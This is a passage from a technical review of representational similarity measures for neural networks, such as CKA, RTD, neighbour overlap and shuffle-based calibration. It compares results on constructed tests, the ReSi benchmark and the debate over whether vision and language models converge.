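Barannikov and colleagues designed two tests on constructed data when they introduced RTD, and later papers reused both. In the rings test, 500 points lie on five concentric rings with radii from 0.5 to 1.5. The rings collapse onto one another, one at a time, until a single ring remains, and each stage should be less similar to the original. In the clusters test, 300 points start as one round cloud drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, then split into two to twelve clusters arranged on a circle. More clusters should mean less similarity to the original cloud.

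Both designs change the number of separate pieces, which persistent homology records, so they seem likely to favour RTD. Islam and colleagues reran them in 2025 with a wider set of measures, and RTD followed the order in both. So did two measures that use no topology, their own manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) at every $k$ they tried and kCKA at small $k$. Gaussian CKA with the median distance as its bandwidth failed both tests.

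A short calculation for the clusters test explains this split. Suppose the points join clusters regardless of their position, the original cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the circle has radius $R$. Moving three or more equal clusters onto the circle adds a variance of $R^2/2$ in every direction, however many clusters there are. With many points, linear CKA between the original and the split cloud is therefore

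$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{1+R^2/2}$$

which does not depend on the number of clusters. At $R=10$ it is about 0.02 for three clusters and for twelve. For two clusters it is 0.014, slightly lower, although two clusters should be the most similar to the original.

Neighbour overlap gets the order right. A point keeps only the neighbours that move with it, so with $g$ equal and well-separated clusters the expected overlap is

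$$\frac{n/g-1}{n-1}\approx\frac1g$$

It falls from 0.50 at two clusters to 0.08 at twelve, as long as $k$ is smaller than the cluster size, which is 25 points at twelve clusters. With a larger $k$, neighbourhoods must include points from other clusters, which may be why kCKA ranked the stages correctly only at small $k$. The test therefore favours local measures in general, and a topological measure's success on it does not show that topology was needed.

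CKA's result is also not clearly wrong. Every point moves the same distance $R$ whether there are three clusters or twelve, so a measure of overall layout can reasonably rate the two cases as equally far from the original.

In June 2026, Wang and Hu found that their symmetric divergence (SRTD) and their rank-based similarity (NTS) followed the expected order on this test, while CKA hardly changed. RTD-Lite, which belongs to the RTD family, gave the reverse order, with the split cloud appearing closer to the original as the number of clusters rose. They conclude that a robust divergence needs the matrix of entrywise maxima, which SRTD uses and RTD-Lite does not.

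Dividing by the 90th percentile probably causes the reversal. The circle is much larger than the original cloud, so this division shrinks distances inside the clusters far more than the same distances in the cloud. Points inside a cluster then merge much earlier than in the original, and RTD-Lite counts the difference in merge times. With more clusters, the same 300 points are spread more thinly, so merges inside clusters come later and the difference shrinks. Wang and Hu's figures for full RTD fit this explanation. The gap between its two directions falls from 13.1 at two clusters to 7.7 at twelve.

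With the maxima, each point first connects to a neighbour from its own cluster, at a distance on the scale of the original cloud. These neighbours become sparser as the number of clusters grows, so SRTD-lite rises for much the same reason that neighbour overlap falls. Wang and Hu compared their measures only with CKA, RSA and other members of the RTD family, and not with a neighbour measure, which could have matched their result.

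Islam and colleagues' good result for RTD on clusters does not necessarily contradict the reversal. They used full RTD and graded each measure by the absolute value of Kendall's rank correlation, which gives a perfectly reversed order the same score as a perfectly correct one.

Wang and Hu also tested the measures on UMAP drawings of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They varied UMAP's neighbourhood size, which controls how much it favours local over global structure, in steps. NTS and SRTD-lite changed smoothly with the setting, but CKA did not. The only known answer here is the order of the settings. Equal steps in the setting may not change the drawing by equal amounts, and the change may not be one that a global measure should detect.

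### Curved lines, moving clouds and outliers

Islam and colleagues added their own constructed tests. One compares 1,000 points along a line that curls into a spiral with points along a line bent into an S. Islam and colleagues treat the two shapes as equivalent because the points have the same order along both lines. They then distort the S until it overlaps itself and the order is lost, which should lower the similarity score. With the median bandwidth, CKA instead scored the undistorted S low and some of the overlapping shapes higher. kCKA, MKA and CKA with a smaller bandwidth all scored the undistorted S highest. RTD showed no trend.

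This design favours MKA, which borrows its kernel from UMAP, a method built to follow curved surfaces. The expected answer also depends on the assumption that only distances along the line matter. For a network whose next layer uses straight-line distances, the spiral and the S are different.

In another design, two clouds of points move apart while each keeps its internal arrangement. This resembles Davari and colleagues' theorem on displaced subsets. As the distance grew, CKA fell, even with a smaller bandwidth, and so did RTD, while kCKA and MKA settled at a high, constant value. Islam and colleagues regard the fall in RTD as a failure because the number of clouds has not changed. But RTD's response follows from its definition, since persistent homology also records the threshold at which the clouds merge, which does change. Islam and colleagues suggest that RTD sometimes behaves like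 CKA because it combines all scales, whereas MKA uses one.

The table collects the results, including those for two older measures. SVCCA drops directions with little variance and then finds the linear combinations of neurons that correlate best across networks. Intrinsic multi-scale distance (IMD) compares the overall shape of two neighbour graphs without using information about which points come from the same input.

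| Constructed test | Gave the expected answer | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rings that collapse | RTD, MKA, IMD, kCKA at small $k$, small-bandwidth CKA | CKA at the median bandwidth, SVCCA |
| Cloud that splits into clusters | RTD, SRTD, NTS, MKA, kCKA at small $k$ | CKA at the median bandwidth, SVCCA, IMD, RTD-Lite |
| Spiral and S | MKA, kCKA, small-bandwidth CKA | CKA at the median bandwidth, SVCCA, RTD, IMD |
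| Clouds that move apart | MKA, kCKA, IMD, SVCCA | CKA at either bandwidth, RTD |

SVCCA's success in the last row means little, since it reported maximum similarity in every version of that test.

Islam and colleagues also compared point clouds with no correspondence, where a good score should stay low. CKA rose with the number of dimensions, and RTD and SVCCA also shifted towards higher similarity. Two independent normal clouds of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, for example, have an uncorrected linear CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 points, this is 0.09 in 100 dimensions and 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions. MKA and kCKA were less affected, although kCKA needed a fairly large $k$ to become stable.

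In a milder version of the test, which perturbed each point slightly, most scores fell a little as the cloud became denser, because neighbours in a dense cloud are easier to reorder. The crossing law predicts this effect for neighbour overlap at fixed $k$.

Soares and colleagues tested how the ordinal indices respond to outliers by moving 2% of the inputs. This design nearly determines the result in advance. A random triplet avoids all the moved inputs with probability $0.98^3$, or about 0.94, so the triplet index can lose at most about 0.06, however far the outliers go. This stability is an advantage when the outliers are noise, but if the 2% are a rare class that one network handles differently, it hides the difference.

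### Matching layers across training runs

Trained networks can also provide tests with a known answer. Two copies of a network that start from different random weights should resemble each other most at the same layer, and neighbouring layers should be more similar than distant ones. Kornblith and colleagues made this a standard check for CKA. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) tests topological RSA in a related way. In its simulations, one layer of a network generates the data, and the measure has to identify the same layer from candidates that include other layers. The paper repeats this test on functional MRI recordings of the brain. To pass, a measure must be sensitive to differences between layers but not to differences between individual networks or brains.

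Wang and Hu applied the layer test to ten copies of a small eight-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. They compared the layers on 5,000 test images and averaged the results over all 45 pairs of networks. With CKA, RSA and NTS, similarity declined smoothly as layers grew further apart, as expected. With the RTD family, however, the first layer was sometimes closer to the last layer than the fourth layer was. Wang and Hu attribute this to the lack of normalisation and the arbitrary choice of the 90th percentile. They ran full RTD on only 500 images because even 1,000 would have taken several days.

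The topological measures, including NTS, showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, but CKA and RSA did not. This layer averages the network's features over the whole image. Wang and Hu interpret the break as a functional change that geometric measures miss. They may be right, but this test can't confirm it, because it establishes that nearby layers should be similar without specifying how large the step at the pooling layer should be.

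Islam and colleagues found a similar difference in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. CKA reproduced the block structure, the long run of nearly identical layers that Nguyen and colleagues had traced to a few dominant images. In the later layers, the block was fainter with kCKA and disappeared with MKA. One would expect this from a kernel that gives every input the same total weight.

### Predictions, seeds and training data

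Networks' predictions can also serve as the known answer for testing a measure. Barannikov and colleagues found that RTD between trained networks correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed. The 2023 survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* reported this result but noted that the relationship needed more experiments.

Those experiments came with a much larger benchmark, published at the ICLR conference in 2025. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets, covering images, language and graphs. (A graph here is a network of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, and the task is to classify the items.) Klabunde had also led the earlier survey of similarity measures. The benchmark has six tests:

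- **Accuracy difference.** Ten networks differ only in their random seed. Pairs with similar accuracy should have similar representations.
- **Output difference.** The same networks, but the comparison uses their predictions on individual inputs.
- **Random labels.** Some networks learn from correct labels and others from labels that are partly or entirely random. Networks with the same share of random labels should be more similar to each other.
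- **Shortcuts.** The training data contain an artificial feature that gives away the label, with varying reliability. Networks trained with the same reliability form a group.
- **Augmentation.** Groups of networks differ in how strongly the training altered their inputs.
- **Layer order.** Within one network, similarity should decline with the distance between layers.

The score for the first two tests and for layer order is a rank correlation with the expected order. The score for the three group tests is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair within a group scores higher than every pair from different groups. Random guessing gives a score of roughly the share of pairs that are within a group, for example 0.17 with five groups of five networks.

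The next table gives the published example for one architecture and dataset in each domain: GraphSAGE on Flickr for graphs, BERT on film reviews for language, and ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes for vision. Orthogonal Procrustes, which measures the difference that remains after the best rotation, represents the alignment family.

| Test (graph / language / vision) | Linear CKA | RSA | Orthogonal Procrustes | Jaccard neighbour overlap | RTD |
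|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.32 / −0.23 / 0.06 | 0.28 / −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.28 / 0.17 / −0.11 | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.09 |
| Output difference | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.63 / 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.33 / −0.18 |
| Random labels | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.27 / 1.00 |
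| Shortcuts | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.47 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.39 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.39 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 0.57 |
| Layer order | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.39 / 0.97 |

RTD's link with predictions did not replicate here. Its correlation with output differences was 0.33 for BERT but slightly negative for the other two networks. On other tests, no measure did better than RTD, which had perfect scores on the augmentation test for graphs and the random-label test for vision.

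No family of measures did best everywhere. Klabunde and colleagues found that linear CKA ranked first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh in graphs over all tests, architectures and datasets. The Jaccard form of neighbour overlap was the best overall choice in vision, although few researchers had used it there, and neighbour measures as a group did well on graphs. RSA did not stand out. The alignment, distance-matrix and neighbour families generally did better than the topological family and the measures based on canonical correlations. The topological family had only two members, RTD and IMD, and IMD ignores the pairing of inputs, so the family's result is not evidence about tree overlap or NTS.

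The winner also changed with the test. For output differences, which is the test closest to what networks do, Klabunde and colleagues would choose Jaccard in vision, distance correlation in language and RSA in graphs. (Distance correlation also compares two whole tables of distances, but centres their rows and columns first.)

Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. Ten networks give only 45 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. For example, the scores of 0.36 for Jaccard and 0.30 for CKA on ResNet-18's output differences are practically the same. All five measures in the table reached 1.00 in the shortcut test for vision, so that test does not distinguish them.

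Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of family. The benchmark contains two versions of the Procrustes measure that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same total size. On graphs, the scaled version had a correlation of 0.63 with output differences, and the unscaled version had −0.18. With random labels in BERT, the unscaled version did better, scoring 0.86 against 0.49. Most comparisons ignore uniform scaling by design, but it evidently carried information about how a network was trained.

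Klabunde and colleagues did not test how each measure's settings affect its rank. The neighbour overlap score depends heavily on these settings, including the number of neighbours $k$. The evaluation set has 1,000 inputs for one graph dataset and 10,000 for the other two, so the same $k$ would cover a tenth as large a share of the inputs in the larger sets. The tests of predictions and training groups also use only the last hidden layer.

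A partial rerun by Islam and colleagues supports the broad pattern: in both studies, local measures did well in vision and on graphs, and global ones did well in language. The rerun used one dataset each for vision and language, all three graph datasets, and its own list of measures. MKA had the best average rank in vision, just ahead of kCKA. CKA was clearly best in language. On graphs, MKA, kCKA and small-bandwidth CKA had the same median rank. But the rerun used the same tests and many of the same kinds of network, so it is weak evidence that the pattern holds elsewhere.

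### Families of language models

Language models with a documented lineage offer a more recent test. Wang and Hu compared 17 of them on 1,000 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They took the vector for the last token (a word or part of a word) from the sixth layer. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs of models outside the Llama family, which made it hard to tell families apart, whereas NTS scores were more spread out. One of the models was a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on the outputs of a larger model. By CKA, this model was surprisingly unlike the Qwen2.5 family, but by NTS-E it was very similar.

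Two choices make the win for NTS less clear. Wang and Hu picked the sixth layer because it separated the models best. They also rescaled each neuron's activations to a common variance before computing NTS, and they describe this step only for NTS. Without it, NTS scores were surprisingly low, especially for Llama models. The rescaling removes the influence of a few neurons with very large variance, which are also a likely reason for misleading CKA scores. A fair comparison would apply the same rescaling to both measures.

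SRTD-lite got the lineage wrong, giving the DeepSeek model and its Qwen parent a divergence of 80 and two unrelated models, InternLM2.5 and Mistral, only 47. Individual bars were more informative than the total. The second-longest bar for the DeepSeek and Qwen pair came from two unrelated questions, one about the bell-ringer of Notre Dame and one about Leonardo DiCaprio, that both had the answer "I have no comment". Such a bar points to specific inputs that one model groups much more closely than the other, and a researcher can read those inputs.

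### Trained and untrained networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the benchmark's verdict on vision. They compared 19 vision models, some with random, untrained weights, on 20 image datasets. Most of the datasets altered familiar images, for example by turning them into sketches or silhouettes, and three introduced new tasks such as recognising flowers. The eight measures were RSA, linear CKA, neighbour overlap, Procrustes distance, canonical correlation, linear predictivity and two ways of matching individual neurons. (Linear predictivity, a common choice in neuroscience, fits a regression that predicts one network's activations from the other's.)

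To measure behaviour, they trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and compared the resulting decisions in nine ways, such as whether two networks made errors on the same images. They quantified separation with

$$d'=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity between two trained networks, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are those between a trained and an untrained one. A $d'$ of 2 means that the two averages lie two standard deviations apart.

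Procrustes distance separated the groups with an average $d'$ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for canonical correlation and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Behaviour also separated these groups well, with a $d'$ of at least 1.68 on all nine criteria, but it hardly separated convolutional networks from transformers, the two main designs for vision models. One of the neuron-matching measures did separate them, with a $d'$ of 1.61, so it detected an architectural difference that had little effect on behaviour.

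Bo and colleagues then correlated each measure's similarity scores with the average behavioural similarity over pairs of models:

| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 |

Procrustes distance, CKA and RSA were among the leading measures, which the authors attribute to these measures' emphasis on global geometry. Neighbour overlap was not among them, but its scores were fairly consistent across layers. When the authors replaced the last layer before the output with layers 60% to 80% of the way through each network, the neighbour overlap scores at $k=10$ still correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the original ones, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for linear CKA.

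This result does not show that local measures are worse in general. A linear classifier depends on how whole classes lie relative to one another, which is mostly what CKA and Procrustes distance measure. If behaviour had meant retrieving the most similar image, neighbour overlap would have had the advantage. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of reading out a representation could change the result.

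The correlations also include the untrained networks. Training changes behaviour so much that any score that separates trained from untrained networks will correlate with behaviour, even if it orders the trained networks poorly. The two main results are therefore less independent than they appear. Dataset size also complicates neighbour overlap. The altered ImageNet sets range from 160 to 1,280 images, so on full sets $k=10$ would cover between 6% and 0.8% of the images.

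The ReSi benchmark tests for finer differences. The networks in each test share an architecture, and in the prediction tests they differ only in their random seed. Such networks tend to agree on the broad arrangement of classes, so the remaining differences are largely among near neighbours, where CKA has little weight. That would explain why Jaccard does best in ReSi's vision tests while CKA does well in Bo and colleagues' comparison. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Doing so would require running both sets of measures on the same networks and separating coarse differences from fine ones.

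*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* used both a local and a global version of CKA and found that the consistency of similarity scores across datasets depends mainly on the networks' training objective. A ranking of model pairs by similarity on one set of images may therefore change on another.

Even with better-matched experiments, behaviour could not show which measure describes geometry correctly. Adding 500 neurons to a network's last hidden layer and giving them zero weight in the classifier leaves every prediction the same, but can change distances, neighbours and spanning trees. A measure that detects the change will correlate less well with behaviour because it describes the representation accurately. Bo and colleagues similarly acknowledge that large networks can compute the same function in different ways internally. The rings and clusters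 avoid this problem because their geometry is known exactly, but they have only two dimensions and a few hundred points, and the geometry of a layer with 768 neurons may be very different.

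## Observed models: neighbour overlap and kernel alignment between vision and language

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, their proposal that neural networks with different training objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know real objects only by their shadows on a cave wall. Images and captions correspond to the shadows, and better networks are supposed to recover more of the reality behind them.

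"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training on more tasks narrows the range of representations a network can learn. If one representation is best, a larger network is also more likely to be able to learn it. The paper accepts that representations may never become identical, because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

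### Ten neighbours as evidence

The main comparison of vision and language in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair of a vision network and a language model, the paper reports the highest neighbour overlap at $k=10$ between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Overlap with the vision networks rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted a sample of web text, and better vision networks also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP, a vision network that learns from images together with their captions, had higher overlaps than the other vision networks, as one would expect. Further training CLIP on ImageNet classification lowered its overlaps.

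Language models whose neighbours overlapped more with those of the vision network DINOv2 also did better on common-sense questions and school mathematics. This adds little to the case that the models represent a shared reality, because larger language models tend to do better on most measures.

Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. Shi and colleagues point out that fully converged networks agree on all distances in Huh and colleagues' idealised analysis. Neighbour overlap tests only which ten inputs are nearest, so it cannot establish that full agreement. If the hypothesis holds in full, CKA should also rise with model quality.

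### Why large models score high by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (ICML 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbic began by identifying two effects that can raise the scores of large models even when the representations have nothing in common.

One effect comes from width. Suppose two networks with $d_x$ and $d_y$ neurons assign independent random vectors to $n$ inputs, and every neuron has mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any neuron of the first network and any neuron of the second is 0. In a sample of $n$ inputs, however, its square averages $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_xd_y$ such covariances, so their squares add up to

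$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

on average. Linear CKA is this sum divided by a normalising term, and the division leaves a chance level of order $d/n$ for two networks of width $d$. The models that Huh and colleagues compared range from about 200 to about 8,200 neurons per layer. Under the formula $d/(n+d)$ from the previous section, random vectors of these widths have a CKA of 0.16 and 0.89 at $n=1{,}024$.

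Width also inflates CKA when the networks do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider two networks in which matching neurons have a correlation of $\rho$ and everything else is independent. With unlimited inputs, their CKA is $\rho^2$. With a fixed number of inputs, it tends to 1 as the networks get wider. A short calculation gives approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d+\rho^2 n}{d+n}$$

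for the values in between. If $\rho=0.5$, the true value is 0.25, but 1,024 inputs give about 0.40 at a width of 256, 0.63 at 1,024 and 0.92 at 8,192. Anyone who plotted these scores against model size would see convergence, although the relation between the networks never changes.

Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, does not depend on width. RSA, a global measure, avoids it too. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA between unrelated representations stayed near 0 at every width.

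The second effect comes from depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare all of them and report the highest score. A vision network with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores is larger than a typical one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\mu$ the average chance score and $\sigma$ a bound on how widely the scores vary, then

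$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]\le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. The bound grows slowly with $M$, and it holds even if neighbouring layers resemble one another. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so in practice the highest score comes from a larger pool of layers whose chance levels are already higher.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects at once by measuring how high the reported score gets when the inputs no longer match:

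1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image now goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers of that network, recompute every score and keep the new maximum.
3. Repeat step 2 between 200 and 500 times.
4. Pool the shuffled maxima with $T$, sort them and read off the value at the 95th percentile. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values. Call it the threshold $\tau$.
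5. Report the calibrated score

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

The calibrated score is 0 for any raw score at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. If the networks are unrelated and the inputs are interchangeable, it exceeds 0 at most 5% of the time. Inputs are not interchangeable when they come in related groups, such as several frames of one video, and the shuffles must then preserve the group structure. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is the same without the maximum.

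In tests of the correction on random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, raw CKA between independent representations rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while calibrated CKA stayed at 0. This held for both Gaussian noise and noise that produces more extreme values. When the representations were given a common signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

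The test of the depth effect used pairs of artificial networks built from unrelated noise, with between 2 and 128 layers each. The raw maximum similarity across layer pairs was higher for deeper networks, while the calibrated maximum stayed level. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum did not work, because the maximum still selected the layer pair that scored highest by chance.

### The global trend shrinks

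Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 17 vision networks and 12 language models, 204 pairs in all. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language models' performance ranking, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
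| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, $k=10$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trends in the local measures survived, while those in the global measures lost about half their strength or more. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, with little evidence that their overall arrangement converges. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's writing on relations between things, and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours.

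A comparison of videos with text gave similar results. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model quality, while neighbour overlap for the two largest video networks rose as the language models improved.

Global similarity is still present even though the global trend is lost. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure, most with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. A correlation of 0.45 also remains, although Gröger and colleagues write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size.

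The correlations are less precise than 204 independent pairs would give, because the pairs include only 12 language models. The Procrustes values come from a smaller set of 48 pairs, with DINOv2 as the only vision family. For the same 48 pairs, the paper's table lists the RV coefficient, an older measure that is identical to linear CKA on centred data. Its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31, while the correlation for linear CKA on all 204 pairs fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The two results differ only because they use different sets of models.

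A correlation describes how steadily a score rises, not how steeply or how high. Raw CKA can therefore have a correlation of 0.86 here and still show the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw. Neighbour overlap is also low in absolute terms. On 1,024 photographs and captions from COCO, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.043 at $k=10$ between middle layers of vision and language models, which is about four times the chance level but fewer than one shared neighbour in twenty.

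### Which layer sets the threshold

In their October 2026 preprint, Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can remove a trend. They start from the exact average of linear CKA over all possible shuffles:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

PR is the participation ratio from the theory sections, the number of directions a representation effectively uses. CKA's chance level therefore depends on effective dimension, and width matters only because it limits that dimension. At $n=1{,}024$, the chance level is 0.02 for two layers with participation ratios of 10 and 40, but 0.20 for two layers with ratios of 100 and 400, even if the number of neurons is the same.

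The chance level of CKA can thus vary widely between the layers of a single network. When the calibration takes the maximum over shuffled layers, that maximum tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level. The observed maximum may come from other layers, and the calibration then corrects the score of the best-matching layers using the chance level of different ones.

Suppose a small language model has a highest CKA of 0.30 with a vision network, and a larger one has 0.40. The best-matching layers have a chance level of 0.05 for both models, but the highest chance level elsewhere in the networks is 0.10 for the small model and 0.30 for the larger one. If these highest chance levels are the thresholds, the calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, and the larger model seems less similar to the vision network. Correcting only the best-matching layers would give 0.26 and 0.37.

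The calibration is still a valid test of whether two networks are related at all. Comparing the calibrated scores of different models is problematic, however, because each model's score depends on layers that may be unrelated to the match.

Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level at $k=10$ is 0.0098 for every pair of layers. If inputs vary independently, shuffled scores differ from that level by only about 0.001, so the threshold is nearly the same for every model. Debiased CKA has a chance level of exactly 0 for every pair of layers.

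Shi and colleagues tested the argument on the same 1,024 images and captions, with the same 17 vision networks and four families of language models. They measured the trend as the Spearman correlation between the score and language model size within one family, averaged over the vision networks.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend of highest CKA, raw | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
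| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, and calibration removed most of the trend or reversed it. In Pythia, each doubling of model size raised the raw score by 0.024 and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained after calibration. Calibration changed the trends of neighbour overlap and debiased CKA by at most 0.06 in every family.

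There is strong evidence that the highest chance level sets the threshold. For three of the families, Shi and colleagues forecast the thresholds from each model's own representations before comparing any new model with a vision network. Using these forecasts and the raw scores, they could predict which of two models would score higher after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons for Pythia, and all 352 predictions were correct. They were less successful at forecasting the effect on a whole trend. They predicted a drop of at least 0.10 for both LLaMA-1 and Pythia, but it occurred only in LLaMA-1.

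If the trend in LLaMA-1 disappeared only because the threshold came from the wrong layers, correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum should have restored it. Shi and colleagues predicted that it would, but the trend came out at −0.88, which goes against their account. Some of the raw increase in LLaMA-1 therefore probably came from a rising chance level in the best-scoring layers themselves, as Gröger and colleagues suspected.

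Shi and colleagues also compared fixed layers, middle with middle and last with last, which avoids taking a maximum. Calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend in any of the four families. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That conclusion is fair, but the data are too limited to support a stronger one. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each, and three sizes can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect trend in either family has a one in six chance of arising at random. Averaging over 17 vision networks does not help much, because every comparison uses the same three language models. Depth, width and size also increase together within these families, so any of them could cause a trend with size.

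The two papers also measure different trends. Gröger and colleagues pool three families of language models, so their correlation partly reflects differences between families, such as LLaMA models ranking above BLOOM models. Shi and colleagues measure the trend only within each family.

This does not explain the papers' clearest disagreement, which is about debiased CKA. In the table by Gröger and colleagues, calibration lowers its correlation from 0.65 to −0.01. But debiasing already removes the chance level that calibration is meant to remove. Shi and colleagues derive a formula that gives debiased CKA's shuffled scores a standard deviation of only 0.0014 at $n=1{,}024$ for any pair of layers. Unless the maximum over layers varies far more than that, calibration should barely change the score. Shi and colleagues also report that their implementation matches the code of Gröger and colleagues,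 so a different formula does not explain the drop. Until someone explains it, the most direct evidence against a global trend is hard to interpret.

### A preprocessing step that reverses both trends

Both papers limit extreme activations before comparing representations, a step taken from Huh and colleagues that affects local measures too. For each input, they find the 95th percentile of the absolute activations across all layers of the model. They average this value over the inputs and clip every activation at that average. Then they scale each vector to length 1.

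Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison for the middle layers of BLOOMZ with the scaling but without the clipping:

| BLOOMZ, middle layers | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of CKA | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Trend of neighbour overlap | 0.84 | −0.92 |

Without clipping, both trends reverse, and larger BLOOMZ models are less similar to vision networks by either measure. This is probably because a few neurons in language models have very large activations, which can dominate both distances and neighbours unless they are limited. Clipping may well better describe what the rest of the network represents. But the claim that larger models agree more on neighbours then applies to clipped representations, and it fails for the original ones in this family at this depth.

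The contrast between local and global measures is therefore weaker than it appears from the first table. With the usual preprocessing, the rise in neighbour overlap remains after calibration in both papers, and the objection about thresholds does not apply to it. Whether CKA also rises depends on which layers one compares and how one corrects for chance. Measuring debiased CKA at fixed layers across a model family with many sizes, with both kinds of preprocessing, would be a much better test than a calibrated maximum.

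### Who is near and how near

Another part of the Aristotelian hypothesis is that the same inputs are near each other in different networks, but the distances between them don't match. The main evidence comes from CKA with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sigma=0.1$. Raw scores were close to 1 but fell to about 0 after calibration, and the scores of most model pairs could no longer be distinguished from chance.

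The raw scores are high because the bandwidth is so small that each input is similar only to itself, as described in the theory section. This also makes the calibrated result uninformative. In the measurements by Koepke and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour among 1,024 was 0.80 in DINOv2. At that distance, the kernel value is below 0.0001, whether the bandwidth of 0.1 is an absolute length or a fraction of the median distance. The captions in OpenLLaMA were even further apart. For layers like these, the kernel contains almost no information about ordinary neighbours, so it could not have detected agreement about their distances.

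The little that remains comes from near-duplicates. Shi and colleagues note that two of the 1,024 inputs have identical captions, and that pair may produce the largest off-diagonal entry in a language model's kernel.

A bandwidth of 0.5 gives neighbours at these distances a noticeable weight, and with it Gröger and colleagues did find similarity above chance. The similarity rose with model size at first, then levelled off and declined slightly for the largest models. This suggests some agreement about short distances that does not keep growing with model size.

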